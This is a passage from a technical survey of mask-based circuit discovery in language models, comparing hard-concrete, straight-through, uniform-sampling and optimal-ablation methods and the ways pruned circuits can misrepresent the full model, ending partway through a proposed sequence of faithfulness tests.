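Removing components one at a time can't show how they work together. An alternative is to give every component or connection its own mask and train all the masks at once. Each mask's gradient then depends on the current values of the others, so once one member of a redundant pair is off, the gradient for the other reflects that it is now needed.

The procedure has five steps:

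1. Freeze the model's weights and attach a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1 to every component or edge.
2. Run the model with $m_i a_i + (1 - m_i)\tilde a_i$ in place of each original signal $a_i$, where $\tilde a_i$ is the replacement.
3. Adjust the masks by gradient descent to minimise the difference between the masked model's output and the full model's, plus a sparsity penalty.
4. Set every mask above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0.
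5. Run the thresholded circuit on new inputs, with the replacement in place of everything outside it.

Training in step 3 improves the blended model of step 2, whereas the researcher wants to know about the circuit in step 5.

In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021), De Cao, Schmid and colleagues used an early version of this method on an LSTM, an older kind of language model, with 1,300 hidden units. They trained masks to choose which units to overwrite, while also learning the replacement values. Overwriting about 5 units at the subject of a sentence was enough to make the model prefer the wrong verb form (singular for plural, or the reverse) in 89% of cases.

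### How a soft mask misleads

Transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale their input to a standard size. One common kind, RMSNorm, divides the input by its root-mean-square size. Suppose that only one retained component, with output $a$, feeds such a layer, and that the replacement is zero. The layer receives $ma$ and returns

$$\frac{ma}{\text{RMS}(ma)} = \frac{a}{\text{RMS}(a)} \qquad \text{for every } m > 0 .$$

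A mask of 0.1 therefore gives the same output as a mask of 1, but a mask of 0 leaves nothing to rescale. If losing the component costs an error of 1, and the sparsity penalty is $0.1m$, the totals are:

| Mask | Error | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gradient descent lowers the mask because this reduces the penalty without raising any other part of the loss. Thresholding at 0.5 then deletes the component, which raises the total loss from 0.01 to 1, ten times what it would be with the component fully kept.

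Real normalisation layers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, so shrinking the mask does eventually increase the error. If $a$ has size 1, the constant (added under the square root) is $10^{-5}$ and the error is the squared loss of signal, the best mask is about 0.016, which is small enough that any ordinary threshold would still delete the component. If the circuit retains several components, their masks can all shrink together, since the layer's output depends only on their proportions.

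A nonzero replacement breaks the exact equivalence, because $ma + (1-m)\tilde a$ is not a rescaled copy of $a$. But a similar error can occur wherever a later step saturates. Suppose a component raises one position's attention score by 20 relative to a single competitor, and its replacement leaves the two scores equal. With a mask of 0.2, the advantage is 4, which still gives that position 98% of the attention. The penalty then pushes the mask towards 0.2, and thresholding removes a component that the attention head depends on.

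Soft masks can also split weight between redundant components. For the redundant pair with output $\min(1, m_1 + m_2)$, masks of 0.5 and 0.5 reproduce the output exactly and incur the same penalty as masks of 1 and 0. Keeping only components with masks strictly above 0.5 would delete both.

### Penalising the probability of being non-zero

One remedy is to make each mask random and penalise the probability that it is not zero, instead of its size. This requires a distribution that can produce exact zeros but still lets gradients through. The usual choice is the *hard-concrete* distribution, which draws a mask as follows:

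$$s = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad u \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1),$$

$$m = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\; s(r - l) + l)\bigr) .$$

Training adjusts $\log\alpha$, and a higher value makes larger masks more likely. The usual settings are $\beta \approx 2/3$, $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$. The sigmoid alone never reaches 0 or 1. The second line stretches its range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips it, so every draw that lands below 0 becomes exactly 0, and every draw above 1 becomes exactly 1. The probabilities for four values of $\log\alpha$ are:

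| $\log\alpha$ | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 | Median mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1 |

The probability of a non-zero mask has a simple formula, so gradient descent can work with it directly:

$$P(m \ne 0) = \text{sigmoid}\bigl(\log\alpha - \beta \log(-l/r)\bigr) .$$

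In the normalisation example, the error is 1 when the mask is zero and 0 otherwise. With a penalty of $0.1\,P(m \ne 0)$, the expected total is $1 - 0.9\,P(m \ne 0)$. This is 0.42 at $\log\alpha = -1$, where the typical mask is small, and 0.11 at $\log\alpha = 3$. A mask of 0.1 now incurs the same penalty as a mask of 1, so shrinking a nonzero mask doesn't lower the total, and making masks smaller also makes exact zeros more frequent. In general, if removing the component adds an error of $E$ and the penalty's weight is $\lambda$, the best solution keeps the component when $E > \lambda$ and drops it otherwise, as a discrete search would.

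However, training may have trouble finding that solution. The error in the example is flat except when the mask is almost zero, so only draws in that narrow range produce a gradient that favors keeping the component. At $\log\alpha = 0$, about 1% of draws fall between 0 and 0.01. But the penalty pushes $\log\alpha$ down at every step.

### Comparing the ways to train a mask

Suppose each mask is 1 with probability $\theta_i$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the others, and training minimises the expected loss, including a fixed penalty for each retained item. If we hold the other probabilities fixed, the expected loss is linear in $\theta_i$, so moving $\theta_i$ to either 0 or 1, whichever gives the lower loss, never increases it. Repeating this for every mask leads to a solution with only zeros and ones. This relaxation therefore has no gap at its optimum, where the expected loss equals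 that of the best discrete circuit. For the redundant pair, the expected error is $(1-\theta_1)(1-\theta_2)$. With a penalty of 0.1 per component, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an expected loss of 0.35, while 1 and 0 give 0.1.

Calculating the gradient for thousands of coin flips at once is difficult. REINFORCE, a general method for random choices, samples binary masks and raises the probability of those that led to a low loss. Its gradient estimates are correct on average but very noisy. De Cao and colleagues compared it with hard-concrete masks over 25 runs on the LSTM. REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to find interventions that used 6 units and worked 88% of the time, while hard-concrete masks took half an hour to find ones that used 4.3 units and worked 92% of the time. With a looser sparsity limit, REINFORCE found interventions that worked 100% of the time but used 20 units.

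The faster methods all give up some accuracy in the objective or the gradient. Hard-concrete masks change the objective because an undecided mask takes a fractional value in two thirds of draws, so the training loss is partly an average over blended models.

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) presents DiscoGP, a method that uses binary masks in every forward pass. It samples each mask from a Gumbel-sigmoid, the two-option version of Gumbel-softmax, rounds it at 0.5, and trains with a straight-through estimator. Each mask is 1 with probability $\text{sigmoid}(l_i)$, where $l_i$ is a learned score, and the sparsity penalty is the average of these probabilities.

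A straight-through estimator runs the model only with masks of 0 or 1, so fractional masks can't lower the loss. The error is instead in the gradient, which depends only on the slopes at 0 and 1. The S-shaped curve from the previous section is nearly flat at both ends, so the estimator may discard that component even though the output depends on it. In the normalisation example, the gradient is too large. At $m = 0$ the output rises at a rate of about 316 per unit of mask, but moving the mask from 0 to 1 changes the output by only 1.

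*Continuous sparsification* sets each mask deterministically to $m = \text{sigmoid}(\kappa s)$, where $s$ is a learned score, and raises $\kappa$ during training. A score of 0.05 gives a mask of 0.51 at $\kappa = 1$ and 0.99995 at $\kappa = 200$. Raising $\kappa$ usually makes masks nearly binary, but not always, because the score can shrink as $\kappa$ grows. At $\kappa = 200$, a score of −0.0195 still gives a mask of 0.02, which is enough for the normalisation example. If the penalty is the sum of the masks, it still rewards small masks.

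Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed *uniform gradient sampling*. Like integrated gradients, it estimates an edge's effect from the average slope between 0 and 1, but it measures the slope at only one point, drawn uniformly at random from that range, so the estimate is correct on average.

Measuring one edge at a time would be too slow, so the method measures a random selection of edges in each run. An edge with inclusion probability $\theta$ gets a mask drawn uniformly from $[0, 1]$ with probability $w = \theta(1-\theta)$, a mask of 1 with probability $\theta - w/2$, and a mask of 0 otherwise. At $\theta = 0.5$, 25% of draws are fractional, compared with 66% for an undecided hard-concrete mask. At $\theta = 0.9$, the method's share falls to 9%. Measuring edges together is a good approximation if the few fractional masks don't interfere much with each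 other.

Hard-concrete masks may work for much the same reason. Their inventors credited the penalty on the number of non-zero masks, but Li and Janson think a better explanation is that random fractional masks roughly estimate the same average slope. Their experiments partly support this. They used the same kind of penalty with both methods but drew the masks differently, and uniform sampling found better circuits.

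### Learning the replacement value

Li and Janson also introduced *optimal ablation*, which replaces a component's output with the constant that minimizes the model's expected loss. An ordinary replacement deletes information about the current input and can also insert false information, such as a name from another sentence. The optimal constant deletes just as much, but it keeps the harm from false information as small as possible. No replacement that ignores the input can do better, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average over the losses of constants, none of which is lower than the optimal constant's.

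For the median attention head or feed-forward block of GPT-2 small on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss with zeros, 33% of that with averages, and 18% of that with values from random other inputs. The choice of replacement also affects how good a whole circuit looks. With averages or values from other inputs, optimised circuits had 84–85% lower loss than the IOI circuit researchers had found by hand, despite being smaller. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-found one had only 29% lower loss.

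Learned constants could let an irrelevant circuit perform the task. To test this, Li and Janson briefly trained constants for random circuits of 400 to 500 edges. These circuits had an average KL divergence of 2.72 from the full model on IOI, compared with 0.18 for the optimised circuit.

Soft masks can also corrupt the constants. Suppose the best constant is 2, and the component's output on some input is 3. With a mask of 0.5, a constant of 1 brings the blend to 2, but once the mask falls to 0, the constant is used alone and should be 2. Li and Janson therefore update a constant only through edges whose sampled mask is exactly 0. After choosing the circuit, they discard the constants and train new ones.

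### What the trained circuits achieved

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) trains hard-concrete masks on edges. Each component can then receive a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately, which takes a lot of memory. The method multiplies each edge's mask by a second mask for the component the edge comes from, because high sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone. The weight of the sparsity penalty adjusts automatically during training to follow a target that rises over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps.

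Bhaskar and colleagues also adapt the rounding threshold to the masks. They average all the masks and search for the threshold that keeps that fraction of them. The threshold usually ended up between 0.2 and 0.8. This rule works well if the masks are nearly binary. But if 100 of 1,000 masks were around 0.5 and the rest were 0, the average would be 0.05, and the rule would keep only 50 of the 100.

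On IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit that matched the faithfulness and performance of ACDC's. Edge Pruning had removed 98.8% of the edges and ACDC 96.8%, so ACDC's circuit had about 2.65 times as many edges. At equal sparsity (96.6%) and with 200 examples, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. The three methods were closer on two simpler tasks. All these scores come from running the rounded circuits on separate test examples, so they include any damage from rounding.

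Bhaskar and colleagues also tested models with known circuits. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into small transformers, to build one model that computes the proportion of x's so far and one that reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly after rounding. This shows that rounding does not always cause errors, even with zero as the replacement. However, the models had only two and three layers, and the reversal program needed its own training settings because it was easy to apply too much or too little penalty.

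Li and Janson compared uniform sampling, hard-concrete sampling, ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small, using two tasks and several kinds of replacement. Uniform sampling had the lowest loss at every circuit size. With corrupted inputs as the replacement, it found an IOI circuit with 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.22. This circuit had 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar loss. They also ran Edge Pruning's own code, which did no better than their simpler hard-concrete version. These scores are also for circuits after thresholding.

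With uniform sampling, all but a handful of the mask parameters moved far from zero, so the threshold hardly mattered. With hard-concrete sampling, many parameters were still near zero after 10,000 training batches. Including the edges with parameters between −1 and 0.5 generally made no difference to performance, but a researcher couldn't say whether those edges belonged to the circuit.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) puts hard-concrete masks on components instead of edges, covering whole attention and feed-forward blocks, attention heads and single neurons at the same time. Training penalises each mask's probability of being non-zero. After training, the method keeps a component if its mask is more likely than not to be non-zero, that is, if its median mask is above zero. A component with a median mask of 0.12 therefore survives,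 although a threshold of 0.5 would delete it. This rule suits the normalisation example, but it can also turn a weak contribution into a full one. When a block's mask falls below the cut-off, the method removes everything inside the block, whatever the values of its neurons' masks.

Haider and colleagues report scores for the binarised circuits. On IOI, their method removed half of GPT-2's feed-forward blocks and 76% of its attention heads, while a circuit from Edge Pruning kept every feed-forward block and removed 43% of the heads. Their circuit had about the same accuracy (95.8% against 95.2%) but a higher KL divergence (0.47 against 0.17). KL divergence was also higher on gendered pronouns (0.34 against 0.07), but almost equal on the Greater-Than task. Part of the difference in size comes from the counting rule, which treats a component as removed from an edge circuit only if it is cut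 off from the rest. Haider and colleagues trained for the right answer as well as for matching the full model, so accuracy is a weaker test of faithfulness here than KL divergence.

Yu and colleagues evaluated DiscoGP by replacing removed components with zeros. Its masks cover individual weights as well as edges, and they are binary throughout, so there are no separate soft scores. The IOI circuit kept 1.8% of the weights and 2.0% of the edges and answered every test example correctly. ACDC's circuit scored 52%, about chance, but the test put it at a disadvantage because ACDC had selected it using values from corrupted inputs instead of zeros.

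In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. To find a circuit, they gave each node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the shared activations) a learned parameter between −1 and 1. The mask is 1 if the parameter is positive and 0 otherwise. They trained the masks with a variant of the straight-through estimator that uses the slope of a sigmoid as the gradient. The loss includes a penalty for each node that stays on, and they replaced each deleted node's activation with its average.

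This method avoids the normalisation problem because its masks never take values like 0.1. Some masks also sit directly after the normalisation layers, where nothing immediately rescales the signal. But training still follows an approximate gradient, and Gao and colleagues found that it often left in a few nodes with almost no effect on the loss. They removed these by hand. They also still had to choose a cut-off. After training, they searched for the number of nodes that exactly reached a target loss of 0.15, so the final circuit may differ in size from the one the masks selected.

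Across 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The researchers pruned both models and scored the binary circuits, so the difference is evidence for training with sparse weights, not for binary masks. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability, so this approach can't currently replace soft masks for large models.

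The table summarises when the scores were measured.

| Method | Masks during training | Main replacement | Scores measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge Pruning | Often fractional | Corrupted input | After rounding |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Mostly 0 or 1 | Several kinds | After thresholding |
| Multi-level node pruning | Often fractional | Corrupted input | After binarising |
| DiscoGP | Always 0 or 1 | Zero | With binary masks |
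| Pruning in weight-sparse models | Always 0 or 1 | Average | With binary masks, after a search for the final size |

### Reporting a mask and its rounding

A circuit should be judged by its score after rounding, but that score alone isn't enough to tell why a result is bad. A KL divergence of 0.6 might mean that training never found good masks, or that it found masks with a divergence of 0.1 and rounding raised it to 0.6. Researchers should therefore report the loss before and after rounding, on the same unseen inputs and with the same replacements. For random masks, the loss before rounding should be computed with each mask fixed at a value such as its median, and the average loss over random draws should be reported separately.

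A histogram of the masks shows how many were well between 0 and 1 before rounding. Their number matters more than their share. If 1% of the masks on GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges lie between 0.05 and 0.95, the histogram looks almost perfectly binary. But that 1% is about 325 edges, nearly as many as the 385 in the whole IOI circuit.

Varying the threshold from about 0.02 to 0.9 shows whether those edges matter. If the loss and the list of edges barely change, the choice of threshold is harmless. If the loss falls sharply at a low threshold, training has probably shrunk the masks of necessary components, as in the normalisation example. Detecting this requires thresholds well below 0.1. A method that uses binary masks in every forward pass has no fractional masks to plot, but applying different cut-offs to its learned parameters gives the same test.

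Reports of variation between random seeds should give separate figures for how well the circuits perform and which components they contain. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 seeds on each of three tasks. Sparsity and KL divergence hardly changed, but for most pairs of circuits, only 50–70% of the edges found in at least one circuit were in both. Two circuits of equal size would then share about two thirds to four fifths of their edges. A list of how often each edge or unit appears is more informative than one example circuit. When De Cao and colleagues ran their method 25 times on verb agreement, overwriting units at every word, three units appeared in every run, while others appeared in 56%, 44% and 32% of runs.

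If the gap is large, researchers can test the in-between masks directly. They set all of these masks to 1 and the rest to their rounded values, then switch the uncertain ones off one at a time, leaving each one off only if the total loss stays within a fixed limit. With 325 uncertain edges, this takes 325 further evaluations, about 1% of the number needed to test every edge in GPT-2 small. Starting from 1 keeps the procedure from removing both members of a redundant pair, but, as with ACDC, the order of testing determines which member remains, so researchers should repeat the tests in several orders.

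## Testing a circuit after its mask has been made binary

A binary mask has no fractional values left to round, but the circuit it selects can still misrepresent the model. The pruning objective rewards any small set of components that gives the right output when everything else is ablated, even if those components don't compute it the way the full model does.

### Circuits that do what the model does not

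A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the work of Gao, Rajaram and colleagues on weight-sparse transformers, whose masks are binary throughout training. The replication used models trained on short stories and mostly confirmed the main finding, that sparse models have smaller circuits than an ordinary model at the same loss. This held for every sparse model on two of the three tasks, but for only two sparse models on the third. The researcher then checked whether the circuits were faithful.

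In one task, the model completes prompts such as "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". The prompts used five male and five female names. As a control, the researcher changed the targets to nonsense, with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these nonsense answers with more than 95% accuracy.

Pruning can create behaviour like this by removing one of two effects that cancel out. Suppose that after a male name, one node adds 3 to the score for "is" and another subtracts 3. The full model doesn't favour "is", but a circuit that keeps only the first node strongly favours it. The search can also choose from about $2 \times 10^{57}$ sets of 30 nodes out of 1,000, enough to encode 190 bits, while the nonsense task needs only one bit for each of ten names. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so pruning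 probably picks up some real structure. But good performance by a small circuit is weak evidence that the model uses that circuit.

The pronoun circuit also leaves out all the nodes that compute where its attention goes. Its attention nodes all belong to a single head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last word to the name. In the circuit, the head spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. The circuit still works because the nodes that carry information through the head respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the head doesn't need to attend selectively to the name.

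Other nodes had different roles in the pruned network than in the full model. In a circuit for choosing "him" or "her", one node's activation at the last word depended on the gender of the first name in the prompt, and the node lowered the score for "him" accordingly. In the full model, its activation there did not depend on the first name. A node in another circuit distinguished questions from statements, but did not do so in the full model. Because these nodes do play those roles in the pruned network, inspecting the circuit more carefully would not have revealed the problem.

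The "him" or "her" task also showed how a circuit can learn a shortcut. The prompts have the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the right continuation matches the gender of the first name. In the training prompts, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 produced a circuit that reached the required loss. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so the shortcut can't be the model's main method.

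Normalisation contributes to these failures even with binary masks. Suppose the full model's final activation has a component of 20 in the direction that favours the correct answer and 40 in other directions. Up to a constant factor, normalisation divides by the total length of 44.7, which leaves 0.45 in the correct direction. A circuit that contributes only 2, all in that direction, is scaled down to 1.0. Dividing by the full model's length instead would scale it down to 0.04.

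Freezing the divisors at the full model's values made the circuits much larger at the same loss. It also made them better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. The researcher tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings might explain the difference.

These results are about pruning and don't show that weight-sparse training is a bad idea. They also aren't direct evidence against the circuits that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues published. The replication replaced deleted nodes with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, whereas the original work used averages. The researcher later thought averages might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes.

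In a reply, another researcher suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the outside nodes instead of always ablating all of them. In the example with the balanced pair, the node that subtracts 3 would then be present in some tests, and the circuit's preference for "is" would disappear. An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise, so the researcher recommended making it choose one pattern of ablations for a whole batch of inputs. According to the researcher, this approach also removes the need to freeze normalisation, but nobody had yet tried it on these circuits.

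### Different circuits for the same task

If many circuits can pass the same test, different searches may return different ones. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, set out to find circuits for the same task that overlap as little as possible. They used DiscoGP, which replaces removed edges with zeros. After finding one circuit $R$, they ran the search again with an extra penalty:

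$$\lambda_o \, \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \text{sigmoid}(l_e) .$$

Here $E$ is the set of all the model's edges, and $\text{sigmoid}(l_e)$ is the probability of keeping edge $e$. Every edge already carries a sparsity penalty, so edges from the first circuit now carry a larger total penalty than new ones. The second search reuses an old edge only if it reduces the rest of the loss enough to offset the extra penalty.

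On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and had accuracies of 91% to 100%. The penalty greatly reduced the overlap, since two IOI circuits that differed only in their random seeds overlapped by 18.5%.

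However, the few edges that the circuits share may account for most of their accuracy. Across 20 IOI circuits found with the penalty, which averaged about 930 edges each, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Random circuits of that size would almost certainly have none in common. Chen and colleagues got over 90% accuracy running those 11 edges alone. Three edges, leading from the input through the first feed-forward block and one late attention head to the output, reached 86.7%. Removing these three edges from the circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52%, about chance.

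The three-edge circuit probably works by counting names. It has no input that directs the head's attention, so the head attends equally to every position. Earlier manual work identified this head as a negative head, meaning that it lowers the scores of the names it attends to. In an IOI prompt, the wrong name appears twice and the right name once, so the head lowers the wrong name's score more. As with the pronoun circuit, equal attention is enough to get the answer right, but the head doesn't attend equally in the full model.

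Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are dispensable. When they split the prompts by the order of the names, they found sparse, accurate circuits for each half that avoided all three. But within each half, the right answer is always the first name mentioned or always the second, so a circuit can succeed by copying from a fixed position without identifying which name is repeated. This makes the split task easier, so success on it is weaker evidence that a circuit can do the original task without the three edges.

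The two IOI circuits are also not independent backups for each other. Deleting the first circuit from the full model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%. The second circuit can do the task when everything else is set to zero, so either the 96 deleted edges that the circuits share include something essential, or the other edges remaining in the model interfere.

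A stricter objective makes circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times on IOI, training some circuits only to choose the right name and others to match the model's full output distribution. The two least similar circuits overlapped by 6% in the first group and 34% in the second. Some of the variety therefore arises because choosing the right name is an easy test to pass.

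Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that very different circuits can do the same task, but the experiments are better evidence. The proof assumes that each component adds a fixed amount to the model's outputs. If there are more possible subsets of components than distinguishable totals, two subsets must have nearly the same total. For GPT-2 small, they count 156 removable contributions, which form at most about $6 \times 10^{45}$ subsets of any one size. But a test that records one of three levels for each of 100 prompts has $3^{100} \approx 5 \times 10^{47}$ possible results, so the proof doesn't guarantee that any two subsets match. Even when it does, it shows only that two circuits match each other and assumes that they match the full model.

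Non-uniqueness means that researchers shouldn't call a discovered circuit *the* mechanism for a task, or conclude from a component's absence that the model doesn't use it. Circuits are still meaningful, and Chen and colleagues stress that the components in them still have causal effects. Two different sets of edges also don't prove that the model has two different ways of doing the task.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested that last inference on the copying task described earlier, where the edges found only for one group of tokens also helped on the others. When they added one group's edges to those shared by all groups, the average improvement on the other groups was 81% to 97% as large as on that group, depending on the model. They also swapped activations at the last position between prompts with rare and common tokens. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activation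 at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between pairs of prompts from the same group and pairs from different groups.

These tests can detect a real difference in mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task where the first token determines whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. It is therefore informative that the tests found no such difference between rare and common tokens, although the control models were tiny and their two rules were very distinct.

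Circuits could differ because the search is unstable, because several subgraphs are equally good, or because the model has several separate routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues found direct evidence for the first two, but say that showing separate routes would require ablating several circuits together. Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but showing that each circuit can do the task with everything else set to zero does not establish this.

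How a study evaluates its circuits can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the edges shared by all token groups, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected edges.

### When the more faithful circuit reproduces less behaviour

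Researchers choosing among several circuits usually prefer the one with the highest faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither benefited from keeping more of the model. They measured faithfulness, $F$, as the negative KL divergence from the full model's output on one set of prompts. A second score, $Q$, was the percentage of answers on new prompts that matched the full model's. They counted a pair as *misranked* if the circuit with the higher $F$ had the lower $Q$.

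They collected circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models, using EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which trains a mask over edges. The table shows the share of misranked pairs when the replacement values for $F$ came from other prompts, averages or zeros. In a misranked pair, the circuit with the higher $F$ has the lower $Q$, and the last column shows the average difference in $Q$.

| Method | Other prompts | Averages | Zeros | Average loss in $Q$, other prompts |
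| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Misranking is common (13.2% to 24.4% in the first column), but the losses are small. $Q$ summarises 300 answers, from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values each. At 98% agreement, the sampling error would be about 0.8 points even if all 300 answers were independent. Many of the misranked pairs may therefore be near-ties that another set of prompts would order differently.

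$Q$ is also not a neutral standard. Geng and colleagues always measured it with replacement values from other prompts, so the higher rates for averages and zeros partly reflect disagreement between types of ablation. On the Greater-Than task, $Q$ measures whether the circuit's answer is a valid later year, not whether it matches the model's. A circuit that matches the model's answer can also be less faithful than one that narrowly misses it. Suppose the model assigns two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A circuit that assigns them 0.49 and 0.51 chooses the other answer, but its KL divergence from the model is 0.0008. A circuit that assigns them 0.99 and 0.01 chooses the same answer as the model, but its divergence is 1.57. $Q$ favors the second circuit on this prompt, although the first is much closer to the model.

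Still, $Q$ does fall when a circuit is seriously damaged. When Geng and colleagues replaced more and more edges of the hand-found IOI circuit with random ones, average $Q$ fell from 99% to 48%. In these experiments with edited circuits, using zeros as replacement values on Greater-Than misranked 53% of pairs, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness scored 26 points lower on $Q$ on average. Using values from other prompts misranked only 4%. The choice of replacement values can therefore lead researchers to prefer a circuit that performs far worse under a different choice.

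Geng and colleagues suspected that ablation puts circuits in unnatural conditions, and that some circuits happen to be less affected by them. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed by at least 0.5 points in $Q$. In both circuits of each pair, they restored the full model's signals on some of the excluded connections and recalculated $F$. They tried up to 50 random sets of connections per pair, and counted a success only if a set that corrected the ranking on the first prompts also corrected it on the new ones. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

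This is good evidence that the rankings depend on what happens outside the circuit. It is weaker evidence that the restored conditions are the right ones, because with 50 attempts a search may find a set that reverses almost any close ranking. Applying the same search to correctly ranked pairs would show how often that happens. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may also supply information the circuit could not compute itself, so they treat restoration as a diagnostic rather than a new measure of faithfulness.

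### Circuits with formal guarantees

All the tests so far use a limited number of inputs and replacement values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a way to prove that a circuit stays close to the model over a continuous range of both. For inputs, the guarantee is

$$\| f_C(z) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of a chosen example},$$

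where $f_G$ is the full model and $f_C$ is the circuit with fixed replacement values. To check it, a program joins the model and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A neural network verifier, which calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, then bounds the difference between the two. A similar construction covers every replacement value that the deleted components could produce on a range of inputs.

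The pruning is greedy, like ACDC's, but each removal needs a proof. On CIFAR-10, circuits that passed an ordinary test on sampled inputs satisfied the guarantee in 46.5% of cases. On three other image datasets, the figure was between 9.5% and 27.6%. The proven circuits always satisfied the guarantee and were slightly larger, with an average of 19.2 filters instead of 16.5 on CIFAR-10. But they took about 50 minutes each to find, compared with 0.23 seconds for circuits tested on samples. Guaranteeing a range of replacement values on the same dataset took about 90 minutes. These were small image classifiers, and current verifiers can't handle large language models.

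The paper also shows why removing one component at a time may not find a minimal circuit. Take two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a network with six nodes:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0 .$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is 1". The network combines all six nodes with $\oplus$, and its output is always $x_2$ because the pairs cancel. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is not minimal, because $v_1$ is correct by itself. Testing one deletion at a time does not reveal this, since deleting any single node breaks the circuit, while deleting $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not.

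Greedy pruning avoids this problem if adding components to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. The paper proves that this holds when the guarantee covers a wide enough range of replacement values, including every value the components take on the guaranteed inputs and every combination of those values. No group of components can then be removed from the final circuit without making it unfaithful. This requirement is a strict version of the suggestion to ablate adversarially, and it rules out circuits that work only because pruning removed one of two offsetting effects.

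Even then, the circuit may not be the smallest possible. To find a lower bound on the size, the paper's slowest algorithm searches for small groups of components whose removal always breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that does. Some of the greedy circuits were exactly that size.

A circuit can be proven faithful without being the only faithful one. In the six-node example, $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ both give the right output for every input, and they share no nodes.

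### A sequence of tests

The following order puts the tests that can rule out a circuit most cheaply near the beginning.

1. Prune the same model on a nonsense version of the task, with the same settings, after checking that the full model doesn't already give the nonsense answers. Plot loss against circuit size for both versions. If the real task doesn't need a clearly smaller circuit at the same loss, the circuit's performance is little evidence about the model.

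2. Repeat the pruning with several seeds. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Then run the edges found in most runs as a circuit of their own. An overlap percentage isn't enough, because a few shared edges may do most of the work. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit can be too strict. On the copying task, the edges shared by all token groups recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy in the largest model.

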